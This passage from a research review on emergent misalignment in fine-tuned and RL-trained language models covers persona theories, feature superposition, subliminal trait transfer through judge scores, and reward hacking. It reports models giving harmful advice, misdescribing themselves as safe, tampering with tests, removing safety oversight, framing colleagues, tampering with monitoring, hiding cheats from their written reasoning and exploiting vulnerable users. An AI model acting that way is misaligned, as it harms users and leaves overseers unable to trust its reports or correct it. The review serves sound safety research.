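Most of these experiments use low-rank adaptation (LoRA), which freezes a model's weights and trains a small number of added ones. Full fine-tuning changes all the weights. *Transplanting, inverting, and preventing a misalignment persona* (Drake and Eberstadt, 2026) used both methods to train Qwen2.5-32B on the same insecure code. Of the model's answers to unrelated questions, 3.4% were misaligned after LoRA and 0.3% after full fine-tuning. The learning rates also differed, so the number of trainable weights may not fully explain the gap.

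Drake and Eberstadt accept that the model contains a misaligned persona, and they could induce misalignment by adding its direction to another model. They argue that training strengthens the persona only when this is an easy way to fit the data. When training can adjust only a few weights, playing a bad character is a shortcut to writing bad code, but when it can adjust every weight, the model can learn the code as a separate habit. Whether the persona is a shortcut also depends on the data, since full fine-tuning on bad medical advice did produce broad misalignment, in about 19% of answers.

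They then repeated the medical training while steering the model away from the persona. The rate of broad misalignment rose to about 28%, whereas steering in random directions caused no increase. In a smaller model from the same family, the rate rose from about 24% to 50%. Steering away from the persona should have lowered the rate if the persona were the only route to broad misalignment, so the model evidently has other routes, and blocking one can make misalignment more common.

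The format of the training examples also matters. Li, Dai and colleagues (2026), in *Emergent Misalignment Is Not Magical*, rewrote conversational training data as code without changing what it conveyed. In one dataset, a user asks what music the assistant likes, and the assistant says it likes out-of-tune recorder solos. In the code version, the user asks for a function that returns the assistant's favourite music, and the function returns the same sentence. Across the models and datasets they tested, the code versions produced about half as much misalignment as the conversational ones.

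Li and colleagues also dispute the finding by Soligo and colleagues that different harmful datasets push a model in one common direction. In Olmo-3.1-32B, the directions for medical and financial advice were similar, with a cosine similarity of 0.77 (1 means identical and 0 unrelated), but those for medical advice and insecure code had a similarity of −0.04. Removing the medical model's own direction cut its rate of misaligned answers from 4.5% to 1.3%, while removing the insecure-code direction raised it to 15.3%. The common direction may therefore be specific to one family of advice datasets.

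### Which questions shift

The effect varies by question even within one model. Schreiber and Goldstein put Betley and colleagues' eight questions to versions of GPT-4o trained on insecure and secure code. On a question about the model's wish, the insecure-code version scored 66% for alignment and the secure-code version scored 98%. On the question from a bored user, they scored 95% and 97%.

Li and colleagues found that they could predict much of this pattern before fine-tuning. They ran the original model on the training prompts and averaged its internal activity, then measured how far its activity on each of 822 prompts from real users was from that average. After fine-tuning, the model gave more harmful answers to the closer prompts. The rank correlation between distance and harm averaged −0.73 over 12 combinations of model and dataset, and was close to zero before fine-tuning. The −0.73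 figure is somewhat inflated, because the researchers averaged the harm scores over groups of up to 20 prompts and reported the result from the model layer with the best correlation.

Zhang and colleagues predicted scores for individual questions, which is harder. They recorded the original model's activity as it read each question, before it wrote an answer, and fitted a regression to the scores that the fine-tuned model later received. The regression explained between 20% and 50% of the variation in scores. Activity from the pretrained model, which had never learned to act as an assistant, also predicted the scores. The model's earlier state therefore accounts for a good part of the pattern, but not all of it, since otherwise every harmful dataset would shift the same questions. These tests used only Qwen2.5 models.

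They also measured how fine-tuning changed the model's activity on each prompt. The changes were in broadly similar directions for training questions and unrelated questions, and they were more similar for unrelated questions that the original model had represented more like the training ones. A new answering habit could spread this way without the model representing a villain.

To test the persona explanation more directly, Li and colleagues told ordinary models to be evil and compared them with models fine-tuned on insecure code. If fine-tuning simply switches on a general evil character, harm should follow the same pattern in both. The correlation between harm and distance averaged −0.75 in the fine-tuned models and −0.08 in the instructed models, though the instructed models ranged from −0.66 to +0.69. In Olmo the two methods gave almost the same figure, so the result counts against a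 uniform evil character in only three of the four models.

### Harmful models that call themselves safe

*Characterizing the Consistency of the Emergent Misalignment Persona* tests whether misaligned models describe themselves in a way that matches their behavior. The researchers fine-tuned Qwen2.5-32B on six harmful datasets and asked each resulting model 350 questions, ten times each. They also showed each model descriptions of a safe AI system and a harmful one, and asked which it resembled.

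Models trained on bad medical, financial or sports advice chose the harmful description at least 96% of the time, which matched their behaviour. They gave at least one harmful answer to 87–93% of the questions. Models trained on insecure code, security advice or legal advice chose the safe description every time, yet gave harmful answers to 65%, 97% and 92% of the questions, respectively. Llama-3.1-70B showed the same division, but slightly less sharply.

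The models then had to pick which answer they would be more likely to give, one of their own or an invented alternative. The insecure-code model picked its own answer 97% of the time when that answer was harmless and 14% of the time when it was harmful. The financial model, by contrast, picked its harmful answers 99% of the time. On a separate questionnaire, however, the models that had chosen the safe description rated themselves as somewhat more misaligned than the original model rated itself.

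Preliminary analysis of the models' internals found one direction that tracked harmful behaviour and another, nearly at right angles to it, that tracked self-assessment. Training can apparently change either without the other, so a developer who used a slanted judge couldn't rely on asking the trained model whether its views had changed.

### Losing the ability to keep characters apart

Costa and Vicente (2026), in *Persona-Model Collapse in Emergent Misalignment*, propose that harmful fine-tuning also damages a model's general ability to play characters. Suppose a misaligned model has to play a tour guide who specialises in Himalayan plants. It should play the role as well as before if training has only made the Assistant more villainous, but if the general ability has degraded, the tour guide's opinions should become cruder and less stable too.

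They gave 100 such characters to four models, including GPT-4o and Qwen3-235B. Each character rated 30 statements about morality from 0 to 5, ten times each. Costa and Vicente computed two measures:

susceptibility = the spread between different characters' average ratings of a statement, averaged over statements

robustness = 1 ÷ the average spread of one character's repeated ratings of the same statement

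Both use the standard deviation to measure spread. Robustness fell by 75% on average after the models were trained on insecure code, which corresponds to repeated answers scattering four times as widely. Answers also moved to the ends of the scale. GPT-4o gave a 0 or a 5 in 19% of answers before fine-tuning and in 73% afterwards. The models did about as well as before on a test of general knowledge, so they hadn't simply become less capable.

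Much of the damage came from fine-tuning of any kind. Fine-tuning on secure code cut robustness by 60% and raised GPT-4o's share of extreme answers to 48%. Susceptibility rose by 70% after fine-tuning on insecure code, so the characters' average answers moved further apart. That seems odd for a model that is losing the ability to distinguish them, but Costa and Vicente read it as a loss of nuance, in which characters who once gave a 2 and a 3 now give a 0 and a 5. The behaviour is clearer evidence of coarser and less reliable role-play than of characters blurring together.

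Their evidence for blurring comes from inside Qwen3-235B. They recorded the model's activity for 1,000 character descriptions and calculated how many directions the differences between characters effectively occupied:

participation ratio = (Σλ)² ÷ Σλ²

Here λ is the variance along one direction, and the sums run over all directions. The ratio is 4 if the characters vary equally along four directions and 1 if they vary along only one. Moving every character the same distance towards evil would leave the ratio unchanged, so it helps separate collapse from a plain shift. In the final layer, the ratio fell by 10.5% after insecure code, about 7 percentage points more than after secure code. Averaged over all 94 layers, the difference was only half a percentage point. With one model and one training run per condition, this is weak evidence for a general collapse.

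Aneja, Mittal and colleagues, in *Intrinsic Guardrails*, found much more stability. They mapped how models represent personality traits, including the Big Five from psychology as well as evil and sycophancy, and reported that the traits' positions relative to one another hardly change when fine-tuning misaligns a model. The two results are compatible, since a model can keep this arrangement while getting worse at combining traits into particular people. But the stability makes it unlikely that fine-tuning disrupts a model's whole understanding of character.

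### How far the persona view can answer

Supporters of the persona view can reply that the shift should not be expected to be even. Several personas usually fit the same data, and a malicious one would show more in answers about ruling the world than in answers about boredom. Wang and colleagues had found that different datasets strengthen different blends of personas. That also fits a result from Domingues and colleagues, who compared pairs of fine-tuned models with identical misalignment rates on Betley and colleagues' eight questions. The typical pair still differed by 0.28 on at least one of the eight behaviours, while resampling the questions alone produced differences of about 0.07.

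The reply also explains much of the effect of format, because an answer in the Assistant's own voice is better evidence about the Assistant than a line of text inside a function.

The persona theory explains the distance results less well. It can account for them if the weight of each persona depends on the prompt, so that the model plays a reckless adviser mainly in conversations like those it trained on. But then the similarity between prompts, rather than the personas, determines how far a shift will spread, so measuring that similarity would be a better way to forecast it.

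The persona side has a stronger argument based on model size, since small models may be unable to infer a malicious character from code. Schreiber and Goldstein found that larger models shifted more, with a correlation of 0.67 for code and 0.90 for medical advice. The code figure depends on a few models above about 200 billion parameters, and Domingues and colleagues saw no clear trend among models of 4 to 70 billion. Both findings would make sense if the insecure-code effect were reliable only above a certain model size. In that case, ten failures among twelve open models would be weak evidence about the largest commercial systems.

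The idea that several characters could fit the training data doesn't explain why LoRA and full fine-tuning give such different results on identical data, or why steering away from the persona increases misalignment. The models' self-descriptions are also hard to explain this way. A supporter could say that a saboteur would naturally claim to be safe, but would then have to explain why a model that gives ruinous financial advice admits to being harmful. And if Costa and Vicente are right about unstable role-play, a change in which character the Assistant plays can't be the full explanation, because the instability also affects characters unrelated to the Assistant.

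This makes a single spill ratio for the slanted judge less informative than it appears. A ratio of 0.3 could mean a modest shift on every question, or a large shift on questions that resemble the rewarded advice and none elsewhere. Li and colleagues' distance measure offers an easy way to look for the second pattern. Before training, a developer could find the prompts on which the slant changes the judge's scores, then check which test questions the policy represents similarly. Li and colleagues have tried the measure only with supervised fine-tuning, so its value for a policy that learns from scores is unknown.

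## The view that traits can spread without any change of character

A model's answers can change on subjects unrelated to its training even if the Assistant's character stays the same. Two concepts may overlap in the model's internal activity, or the judge's scores may happen to favour text that also shifts an unrelated preference. A slanted judge could then have side effects without selecting any persona, so finding side effects would not prove that the character had changed.

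### Concepts that share a direction

A language model represents far more concepts than its internal activity has dimensions. A layer whose activity consists of 4,000 numbers has room for only 4,000 directions at right angles to one another, so many concepts end up with directions that overlap. Researchers call this superposition. In *Understanding Emergent Misalignment via Feature Superposition Geometry*, a paper from 2026, Minegishi and colleagues propose it as a cause of emergent misalignment. Training that strengthens one concept also strengthens its neighbours, by an amount that depends on the angle θ between their directions:

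change in neighbour = change in trained concept × cos θ

Suppose the directions for "trust the AI" and "don't let people shut the AI down" in a model's activity are about 73 degrees apart, a cosine of 0.3. If training pushes the activity 2 units along the first direction, it also moves 0.6 units along the second. If each unit adds 1 to the log-odds of the matching answer, pro-AI advice rises from 30% to 76% of answers, and opposition to shutdown rises from 10% to 17%. The second increase in log-odds is 0.3 times the first, the same as the cosine, and the calculation doesn't involve persona weights. A concept at a right angle to the first would not change, and one at a wider angle would become weaker.

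Minegishi and colleagues tested the idea by using sparse autoencoders to find features that respond to training data known to cause misalignment. These features were closer to features for harmful behaviour than those that respond to harmless data were. Removing the training examples closest to the harmful features reduced misalignment more than removing examples at random.

The test supports the geometric explanation but doesn't show why the features are close. Two traits may have close features because they often appear in the same people in pretraining text, in which case the overlap is part of how the model represents a persona. The geometric explanation differs from a change of character only when the features are close for some other reason, such as shared vocabulary or too little space in the model to keep them apart.

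### One trait on many topics

A single trait can also spread across topics without other traits spreading with it. In *Is Persona Generalization Predictable?*, Mukherjee, Goel and colleagues (2026) fine-tuned five open models on unsafe or sycophantic answers about one subject and measured how often the same behaviour appeared in answers about other subjects. They use "persona" for any consistent pattern of behaviour that a short phrase can describe, such as "unsafe", so they measured something closer to a trait than to a whole character.

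They found that the rate on a new subject follows from the rate on the trained one:

Φ⁻¹(rate on new subject) ≈ α + β × Φ⁻¹(rate on trained subject)

Φ⁻¹ is the probit function, which converts a percentage into a position on the bell curve, so that 50% becomes 0 and 84% becomes about 1. With invented values of −1 for α and 0.6 for β, a model that gives unsafe medical advice half the time would give unsafe home-repair advice 16% of the time. If the medical rate rose to 84%, the home-repair rate would rise to about 34%.

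For each pair of subjects, models from different families fell on roughly the same line, and changing the learning rate or training length mostly moved them along it. A line fitted without one model predicted that model's rates well for sycophancy (median R² of 0.94, where 1 is perfect) and less well for unsafe advice (0.67). Sycophancy was about as common on new subjects as on the trained one. Unsafe advice spread less, especially when Mukherjee and colleagues trained only the last few layers.

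Sycophancy that spreads across law, finance and sport could mean that a model has taken on a new character, or that it has learned one habit that applies everywhere. With the trust-the-AI judge, spread across topics would be even weaker evidence of a new character, because the judge's bonus covers every topic and so rewards the spread directly. Odd verbal habits can spread too. *The Persona Hierarchy Model* (2026) cites an OpenAI report that a quirk trained into one ChatGPT persona, the use of creature words, surfaced throughout the deployed model.

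### A judge's favourite animal

In subliminal learning, a model picks up a trait from training text that is unrelated to that trait, unlike the text in the experiments discussed so far. In the original version, a "teacher" model whose system prompt tells it to love owls writes lists of numbers. A "student" copy of the same model is trained to imitate the lists, and it then prefers owls too. According to *Why Subliminal Learning Needs So Much Data* (2026), demonstrations usually take tens of thousands of examples.

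A judge doesn't supply text to imitate, so it was unclear whether its scores alone could have this effect. *Subliminal Reinforcement Learning* (Kim and Choi, 2026) tested this with GRPO on two small models, Llama-3.2-1B and Qwen3-1.7B. The judge was a copy of the policy's starting model that either had a system prompt saying it loved a certain animal or had been fine-tuned to prefer one. The policy wrote lists of invented words or of numbers such as 3.14, and was never shown the name of the judge's favorite animal. The judge scored each list by the log-probability it assigned to it. The rules barred the animals' names, and a list that broke the rules got the lowest score in its group. Each run lasted 80 steps and covered 20,480 lists, about as many examples as the imitation experiments use.

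Training of this kind changes a model's taste in animals whatever the judge prefers, so Kim and Choi trained policies in pairs. Both started from the same weights and saw the same prompts, but one judge liked, say, sloths and the other lemurs. The researchers then measured each policy's preference margin B, the average log-probability of "sloth" minus that of "lemur" across 40 unfinished statements about the model's favourite animal. The transfer S is half the difference between the two changes:

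S = ½ × (change in B with the sloth judge − change in B with the lemur judge)

One Llama experiment shows why the pairs were necessary. Over eight pairs, the margin fell by an average of 0.59 with the sloth judge and 0.77 with the lemur judge. Both policies moved towards lemurs, but the one trained with the sloth judge moved less, which gives an S of +0.09 in favour of sloths. A researcher who looked only at the sloth judge's policy would have concluded that a sloth-loving judge makes a model like sloths less.

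#### How a number list can carry a preference

When GRPO makes a high-scoring list more likely, it also shifts the animal preference slightly, because both depend on the same weights. Kim and Choi call the size of this side effect k. If k is positive, making the list more likely moves the policy towards sloths. For the first training step,

S ≈ η × Σ d × k

where η is the learning rate, d is half the difference between the two judges' advantages for a list, and the sum runs over all the lists. The sum is proportional to the covariance of d and k, so the preference transfers if the lists that the sloth judge favours more than the lemur judge does also tend to be lists that push the policy towards sloths.

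For example, four lists could have d values of +0.2, +0.1, −0.1 and −0.2, with the judge's preference held fixed. If their k values are 3, 1, −1 and −3, the products of d and k sum to 1.4 and the policy moves towards the judge's animal. If the k values are in the opposite order, the sum is −1.4 and the policy moves away. If d and k are unrelated, the products tend to cancel.

Kim and Choi divide the process into four stages, any of which can fail:

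- Emission: the judge's animal has to affect its scores. With invented words, judges favoured strings that shared letters with the animal's name. With numbers, the animal in the judge's prompt gave it a slight taste for larger or smaller ones.
- Absorption: the lists that the judge favours have to be ones that push the policy towards the animal. The correlation between d and k ranged from −0.47 to +0.42.
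- Transfer: the small pushes have to add up over 80 steps, although the policy keeps changing and a list that helped at first may later do the opposite.
- Behaviour: the shift has to reach words the policy would actually say. In one case, "sloth" gained probability inside the test statements, but "Sloth" at the start of an answer did not.

#### What happened in the 48 cells

Kim and Choi's experiment had 48 combinations of two policies, two ways of making the judge, two kinds of list and six pairs of animals. They excluded two because the starting model wrote too few valid lists. They found transfer in 17 of the other 46 at a 5% false-discovery rate, so about one in twenty such findings should be a fluke. In all 17, the policy moved towards the judge's animal, and six of them used lists containing only numbers. Emission occurred in 45 of the 46, so most failures to transfer came after that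 stage.

To check the cause, they split each score into the part the two judges agreed on and the part they differed on, and trained on the shared part alone. In the two cells they tested, S fell from +0.073 to −0.034 and from +0.089 to +0.004, while the policies moved about as far from their starting point as before. This is good evidence that the preference came from the difference between the judges. However, doubling the part they differed on had no reliable effect.

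The transfer was small. Across the established cells, S averaged about 0.035, meaning that the ratio between the two names' probabilities differed by a factor of about 1.07 between the paired policies. Kim and Choi sampled actual answers in twelve cells. In two of them, the share naming the judge's animal shifted towards the judge by less than one percentage point, and neither shift was statistically significant after correction for the number of tests. Longer training may not increase the effect. In one cell that they ran for 160 steps, S peaked at 0.100 near step 48 and then fell to 0.018.

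Transfer also depended on a close match between judge and policy. When Qwen judged Llama or Llama judged Qwen, no cell met the criterion, and the average S was about 0.002, compared with 0.016 for same-model judges. The new judges were still biased towards their animals, but the bias favoured different lists. Larger judges, with 8 billion parameters, produced no detectable transfer in any of 16 tests, even when they came from the policy's own family. A small effect remains possible, but developers have less reason to worry about this kind of transfer when a separate, larger model is the judge than when a model scores itself.

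The scoring method is a further reason for caution, because most judges rate an answer's quality and few developers would score text by its log-probability alone. But the transfer was about the same when Kim and Choi kept only the order of the eight scores in each group. A judge that ranks answers could therefore have a similar effect if its ranking contained the same slight bias.

#### Why this doesn't look like a new persona

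The experiments with other prompts make it unlikely that the policy had picked up the character of an animal lover, which is how a supporter of the persona view might explain the bias. When Kim and Choi told some judges "You hate X" instead of "You love X", the judges still largely preferred the same numbers. They also trained policies with these judges in six cells. Transfer occurred in five of the six cells with the loving judge, in three with the hating judge and in two with a judge told only that it had "read about" the animal. Most of the bias therefore came from having the animal's name in the prompt. When both judges' prompts named both animals and differed only in which one the judge liked, the bias shrank to a fifth of its usual size or less.

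The policies didn't come to prefer animals in general, either. In one Qwen cell, the probability of "warbler" rose while the probabilities of the eleven other animal names fell. That cell had a leak, since up to 18% of the early lists contained words such as "squishy" that suggest the other animal, a slug. But "warbler" also gained more than any other animal name in a cell that used only numbers.

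### Judges that like rude, harsh or persuasive answers

A taste for warblers is harmless, so Kim and Choi repeated the experiment with traits that a developer would want to avoid. One judge's system prompt said that it loved being rude, harsh or persuasive, and the paired judge's said that it loved being polite, gentle or neutral. The policies still wrote only invented words or numbers. Kim and Choi then measured how the policies completed statements about their own manner, such as "I am", using 40 pairs of policies in each of twelve cells.

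By the end of training, six cells showed reliable transfer, four of them towards the judge's trait: harshness in both Qwen cells, persuasiveness with Qwen's invented words, and persuasiveness with Llama's numbers. The largest effect was for harshness with Qwen's invented words, where the average S was 0.95 times its standard deviation across the pairs. That figure measures how consistent the effect was, and the practical change was small. When the policy had to choose between descriptions of itself, its answer probabilities implied a shift towards the judge of at most one percentage point. Kim and Choi call this a safety risk because the trait appears in neither the rubric nor the training text. But they measured how the policy describes itself rather than whether it is rude to users.

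In the other two cells, the policies ended up shifted away from the judge's preference. With number lists, the Qwen policy scored by a judge that preferred rudeness ended up less likely to call itself rude than the one scored by the polite judge. The policy scored by the judge that preferred persuasiveness moved towards that preference early in training and then reversed.

These reversals are hard to explain as the selection of a persona. If the policy could play a rude character, that character's number lists should resemble those of a model prompted to be rude, so the rude judge should score them well and training should give the character more weight. The covariance account can explain the reversals because d and k can have opposite signs. There was also no sign of a generally unpleasant character. In the same Qwen setting, the harsh judge made the policy harsher while the rude judge made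 it less rude, although harshness and rudeness tend to go together in people. These were separate runs with separate judges, so they are only weak evidence of what a direct test would find.

### Telling a new character from other kinds of spread

A direct test for the trust-the-AI judge would be to measure many traits in one policy before and after training and see which changed together. If the persona view is right, the traits that change most should be those on which the persona differs most from the ordinary assistant. Researchers could therefore write down beforehand what people who defer to AI tend to be like, then check whether those traits changed most.

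The tools for this exist. For *The Assistant Axis* (2026), researchers built persona vectors for 240 traits, such as "dramatic" and "acerbic". *Implicit Personality Representations in Humans and LLMs* (2026) compared trait directions in Qwen2.5-7B with a human standard, a map of traits built from millions of ratings, and found that the same traits go together in both.

That match also makes the test harder to interpret. If traits that people associate with each other have similar directions in the model, strengthening one will strengthen the others through overlap alone, and the result will look like a new character. The most informative traits are those for which the two explanations predict different results. Some traits may have similar directions in the model but be unrelated in people, and if only these changed with the rewarded stance, overlap would be the better explanation. Others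 may go together in people but have perpendicular directions in the model. A persona would be the better explanation if only those changed.

Replacing the judge with one that has the same slant but comes from another model family would help to rule out the subliminal route. The new judge would still reward visible advice to trust the AI, so a persona shift should still appear. A shift that depended on accidental matches between the judge's scores and the policy's weights should mostly disappear, as it did for Kim and Choi.

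The other test is to remove a persona's direction from the model's activity and see whether the spread stops. Emergent misalignment passed this kind of test in experiments by Wang and colleagues and by Nadaf, but plain preferences can pass it too. In *Subliminal Learning Is Steering Vector Distillation*, Blank, Bhatia and colleagues (2026) studied student models that had acquired a favourite animal by imitating number lists. Fine-tuning had shifted each student's internal activity mainly along one direction. Undoing the shift along that direction removed more than half of the animal preference, and adding the direction to the original model produced the preference without any training.

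A direction that controls a behaviour is therefore not necessarily a persona. Blank and colleagues found that student models learned random directions with no recognisable meaning when their teacher's activity had been shifted along them. For a direction to count as evidence of a persona, researchers should derive it from descriptions of a character on subjects absent from training, and fix it before they look at how the policy changed. Removing it should then do more to reduce the traits that the judge never rewarded than removing only the direction for "trust the AI" does.

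The result may still be unclear if the two directions are nearly the same. *Stable and Explainable Personality Trait Evaluation in Large Language Models* (2026) uses a simplified model that treats traits as directions. It proves that subtracting one trait leaves another intact when the two are at right angles, and that separating them gets harder as they align. A failed removal would not rule out a persona either, since Drake and Eberstadt's model became more misaligned when they steered it away from a persona during training. The clearest result would be a policy that still tells users to trust the AI after the removal but no longer shows the character's other traits.

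## Whether scores alone can produce a broad shift

In most of the experiments described so far, a model learned to copy finished answers. A judge only scores answers that the policy writes itself, and the three views differ on whether that can cause a broad shift. If training selects a character, scores should also cause a shift, since some characters' answers score higher than others'. If the recipe matters most, switching from imitation to RL could shrink or remove the shift. Kim and Choi's judges did pass on hidden traits through scores, but the effects were tiny. When researchers rewarded visible bad behaviour instead, the results ranged from open villainy to no broad change.

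### OpenAI's reward for bad advice

Wang and colleagues ran their RL experiment on o3-mini, an OpenAI model that writes out its reasoning before it answers. They also used a "helpful-only" version, which had similar post-training without the safety data and so refused fewer requests. Before the RL training, both versions scored 0% for misalignment on the team's 44 test prompts.

The team trained the two models on synthetic prompts about code, health, law and car maintenance. The judge was o1, another OpenAI model, prompted to reward insecure code or inaccurate advice. The team also trained other copies of the two models with a judge that rewarded secure code or accurate advice.

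As training on bad answers went on, the models became more misaligned but also less coherent, and a rater can mistake nonsense for malice. Wang and colleagues therefore reported results for the last saved copy with under 5% garbled or off-topic answers, and under 15% when refusals and absurd jokes also counted. This copy was close to the most misaligned one that still made sense. The results show what such a reward can do, but a developer who stopped training earlier would probably see less misalignment.

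The copies rewarded for bad answers became significantly misaligned in many of the domains, while those rewarded for good answers never did. The shift took many more training steps than with SFT and was much stronger in the helpful-only model. In one run, the judge rewarded wrong health advice, but the safety-trained o3-mini never learned to score well and never became misaligned.

The models' reasoning gives some direct evidence of a change of character. Before training, o3-mini's reasoning often mentioned that it was answering as ChatGPT. Afterwards, copies rewarded for bad answers sometimes named a different persona, such as "AntiGPT", an "edgy persona" or "DAN" ("Do Anything Now"), a character from a well-known jailbreak. When asked for its views on women and men, one helpful-only copy trained only on insecure code mentioned a "bad boy persona" in its reasoning and answered that men lead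 and women support them. An AI rater found such references on substantially more prompts in the copies rewarded for bad answers than in the original model or in copies rewarded for good advice. This fits the toxic persona latent that the same team found in GPT-4o, though a persona named in the reasoning may not be what caused the answer.

### How little a score has to convey

In supervised fine-tuning (SFT), the model learns to copy thousands of long answers from another model that was instructed to be wrong, so it might pick up that model's disposition from the text. A score is a single number, which gives the model far less information. Because scores had a broad effect too, Wang and colleagues infer that general misalignment is "easy to specify", perhaps because the model already has a representation of it.

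If a judge only marks answers as good or bad, each mark carries at most one bit of information. Picking one character out of a thousand equally likely ones takes about ten bits, and one out of a million takes about twenty. Thousands of marks are therefore plenty to select a character that already exists in the model, but describing a new one from scratch would take far more. Soligo and colleagues also found that general misalignment was the easier solution for a model to learn, though they used supervised fine-tuning (SFT) rather than scores.

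However, OpenAI's judge rewarded overtly bad answers, either insecure code or wrong advice, so nearly every score favoured the same sort of character, and an honest assistant did badly on every prompt. The trust-the-AI judge mostly scores quality, so an accurate, considerate assistant would do well and would lose only a small bonus by sending the user to a doctor. OpenAI's result therefore shows that scores can select a character when they strongly favour it, but leaves open whether a slight preference would be enough.

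In distillation, a student model learns from a teacher model. In *Examining the Impact of Data and Training Methods* (Askin, Ustaomeroglu and colleagues, 2026), students wrote their own answers to harmless prompts, and a misaligned teacher supplied only the probability that it would have given each token (a word or part of a word). The students became misaligned, more so than students that copied the teacher's answers. But the teacher scored every token and had started from the same model as the student, so its signal was much richer than one number per answer.

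Wang and colleagues also studied a case where nobody asked for bad answers. Another model in the o3-mini family was learning to program through RL, and its grader did not detect when the model tampered with the tests that checked its code. By the end of training, the model cheated about 80% of the time. Researchers call this reward hacking, which means earning the reward without doing the task.

The cheating model scored 0% on the misalignment test that had exposed the bad advisers. But it was more likely than a copy trained with a stricter grader to give confident answers to questions it lacked the tools to answer, and to remove safety oversight when this helped with a goal it had been given. These habits extend beyond programming, but they are closer to cheating than to malice. The comparison with the bad advisers isn't clean, because the tasks differed as well as the rewards, but it suggests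 that a reward that merely allows bad behaviour has a narrower effect than one that requires it.

### Cheating in open models

Anthropic's cheating version of Claude, described earlier, went much further than this and sabotaged safety research. Outsiders can't examine Claude's weights or training tasks, so a team at the UK government's AI Security Institute tried to reproduce the result with open models. In *(Some) Natural Emergent Misalignment from Reward Hacking in Non-Production RL*, Golechha, Black and Bloom (2026) trained two sizes each of Olmo 3 and GPT-OSS, from 7 billion to 120 billion parameters, on competitive programming problems. The reward came mostly from passing automatic tests, with no AI judge. The team left three loopholes open, including one that let a model end the program before the tests could fail.

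A model can't earn rewards from a loophole it never tries, so the team drew the models' attention to the loopholes in two ways. In the prompted setting, the system prompt described the loopholes and told the model not to use them. In the document-trained setting, the models first trained on about 70,000 invented articles and blog posts that described the loopholes. After brief SFT on following instructions, they went through RL with no hints. The "no-hack" baselines went through the same RL with the loopholes closed.

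All four models learned to cheat in the prompted setting, but only the Olmo models did in the document-trained setting. The team then gave the models four of Anthropic's original six tests, with a stricter rater that didn't count confusion or gibberish as misalignment. Across the twelve cheating runs for which they list results, the aggregate misalignment rate was 2.3% in one and between 4% and 15% in the rest. The highest rate, 14.8%, came from one of several runs in which the team had mistakenly combined the documents with the prompts. Rates in these combined runs were not notably higher overall.

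Much of the aggregate comes from one test, "frame colleague", which checks whether a model will frame a colleague. A document-trained Olmo-7B with an aggregate of 12.8% failed this test 65% of the time and each of the other three between 2.5% and 5.5%. The aggregate works out as the sum of the four rates divided by six, the number of tests in Anthropic's set, so without "frame colleague" it would have been 2%. In the run with the highest aggregate, the model failed "frame colleague" 71% of the time. A bad character should show up in more of the tests, unless the others are poor at detecting it.

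The baselines weaken the result further. In the document-trained setting, the increase over the no-hack baseline was significant for Olmo-32B. It was less clear for the Olmo-7B run with 12.8%, because the baseline had also drifted towards misalignment. Even before any RL, training on the documents had made Olmo-32B and GPT-OSS-120B significantly more misaligned, so the scores can't have caused the whole shift. In the combined setting, GPT-OSS-120B learned to cheat but became less misaligned.

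Golechha and colleagues also tried training prompts that openly asked for the cheating. This remedy had worked for Anthropic, and it should help if the persona view is right. In Olmo-7B, however, the worst results on "frame colleague" and on a test of tampering with monitoring came from runs with these prompts. The team doesn't consider this pattern clear, but it doesn't support the persona explanation.

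The modest rates may be due as much to the models as to RL. Fine-tuning Olmo-32B on insecure code with SFT raised its aggregate rate by only about 4 percentage points. The same model reached 5.7% to 6.4% in the cheating runs the team lists for the two main settings, so for Olmo-32B, training on scores doesn't look much weaker than training by imitation.

In two pairs of Olmo runs, models trained with a KL penalty of 0.02 sometimes cheated while their written reasoning described an honest attempt at the problem. Unexpectedly, this happened less often without the penalty. Misalignment was greater where the reasoning mentioned the cheat. The team suggests that a model that cheats without reasoning about it may have memorised the trick. They haven't repeated the comparison enough to be sure, but developers who rely on reading a policy's reasoning would want to know whether the penalty makes that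 reasoning less truthful.

### Frequent cheating without a bad character

In *Reward Hacking Without Egregious Misalignment in an RL-Only Setting*, Yudelson and Ivanov left out both the documents and the hints. They trained GPT-OSS-120B and Moonshot's Kimi K2.5, without a KL penalty, on a large and varied set of coding tasks with loopholes, and let the models find the loopholes themselves.

Both models came to cheat often. GPT-OSS often wrote "let's cheat" in its reasoning before doing so. The researchers had designed the tests in one set of tasks so that no single trick would defeat them all, but GPT-OSS replaced the program that ran the tests with a dummy that always reported success. The models also cheated on new tasks, including a chess match against a strong engine, although they often gave up if their first trick failed.

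Broad misalignment hardly appeared. On Betley and colleagues' questions, the misalignment rate stayed around 1%. On Anthropic's six tests, it was near zero before and after training, except that Kimi sometimes tampered with monitoring at both stages. An automated audit of GPT-OSS found no systematic differences in its behaviour.

The researchers tried to provoke a change of character by adding a prompt partway through training saying that reward hacking was "profoundly unsafe" and a clear sign of a misaligned model. On the persona view, continuing to cheat after such a warning is strong evidence of bad character. The cheating dipped and then recovered, but the misalignment tests showed essentially no change. The models never mentioned the warning in the transcripts the researchers read.

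Yudelson and Ivanov think the models learned a set of tricks and a mild tendency to use them. They concede that their training may have been too short or poorly tuned, especially for Kimi, and nearly all the tasks involved software. The documents in the other experiments may have taught models to treat reward hacking as a single trait of bad characters. But the documents can't fully explain the misalignment, because it also appeared in the prompted settings of both Anthropic and the UK team, which used no documents.

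The choice of models doesn't fully explain why RL on coding tasks didn't produce broad misalignment. Kimi and GPT-OSS both became broadly misaligned when Yudelson and Ivanov trained them with SFT, as Betley and colleagues had done with other models. But the SFT and RL runs also trained different behaviours, so some of the difference may come from what the models learned rather than how they learned it.

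### A judge that predicts what users like

Automatic tests don't encode preferences about advice, so the closest setup to a slanted judge is in *Safety Training Modulates Harmful Misalignment Under On-Policy RL* (Eshuijs, Wang and Fokkens, 2026). The researchers used GRPO to train 11 chat models, with 0.5 to 14 billion parameters each, and rewarded answers that a judge predicted would satisfy the user. The judge, Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct, was given notes on what each simulated user wanted, such as an excuse to drink. Half the users were "gameable", meaning they wanted approval for something harmful or agreement with their politics. A safe answer could still score well, for example by asking the user a thoughtful question.

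For each model, Eshuijs and colleagues measured

exploitation gap = harm score with gameable users − harm score with other users

where a separate AI rater supplied the harm scores, and they took the largest gap that appeared during training. In "Therapy Talk", where the model acts as a life coach, larger models exploited users less: the rank correlation between size and the gap was −0.84. The sign flipped in the other two settings. It was +0.81 in "Action Advice", where a general chatbot hears from people tempted to try something harmful for the first time, and +0.72 for political questions.

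To find out why, they changed Action Advice in stages to make it more like Therapy Talk. Telling the model it was a therapist was enough to remove the link between model size and exploitation. The pattern approached that of Therapy Talk only after they also explicitly said that certain users were vulnerable and removed differences in writing style between the two groups of users. Larger models seem better at heeding an explicit warning, but also at noticing from a user's tone that they want approval and exploiting that.

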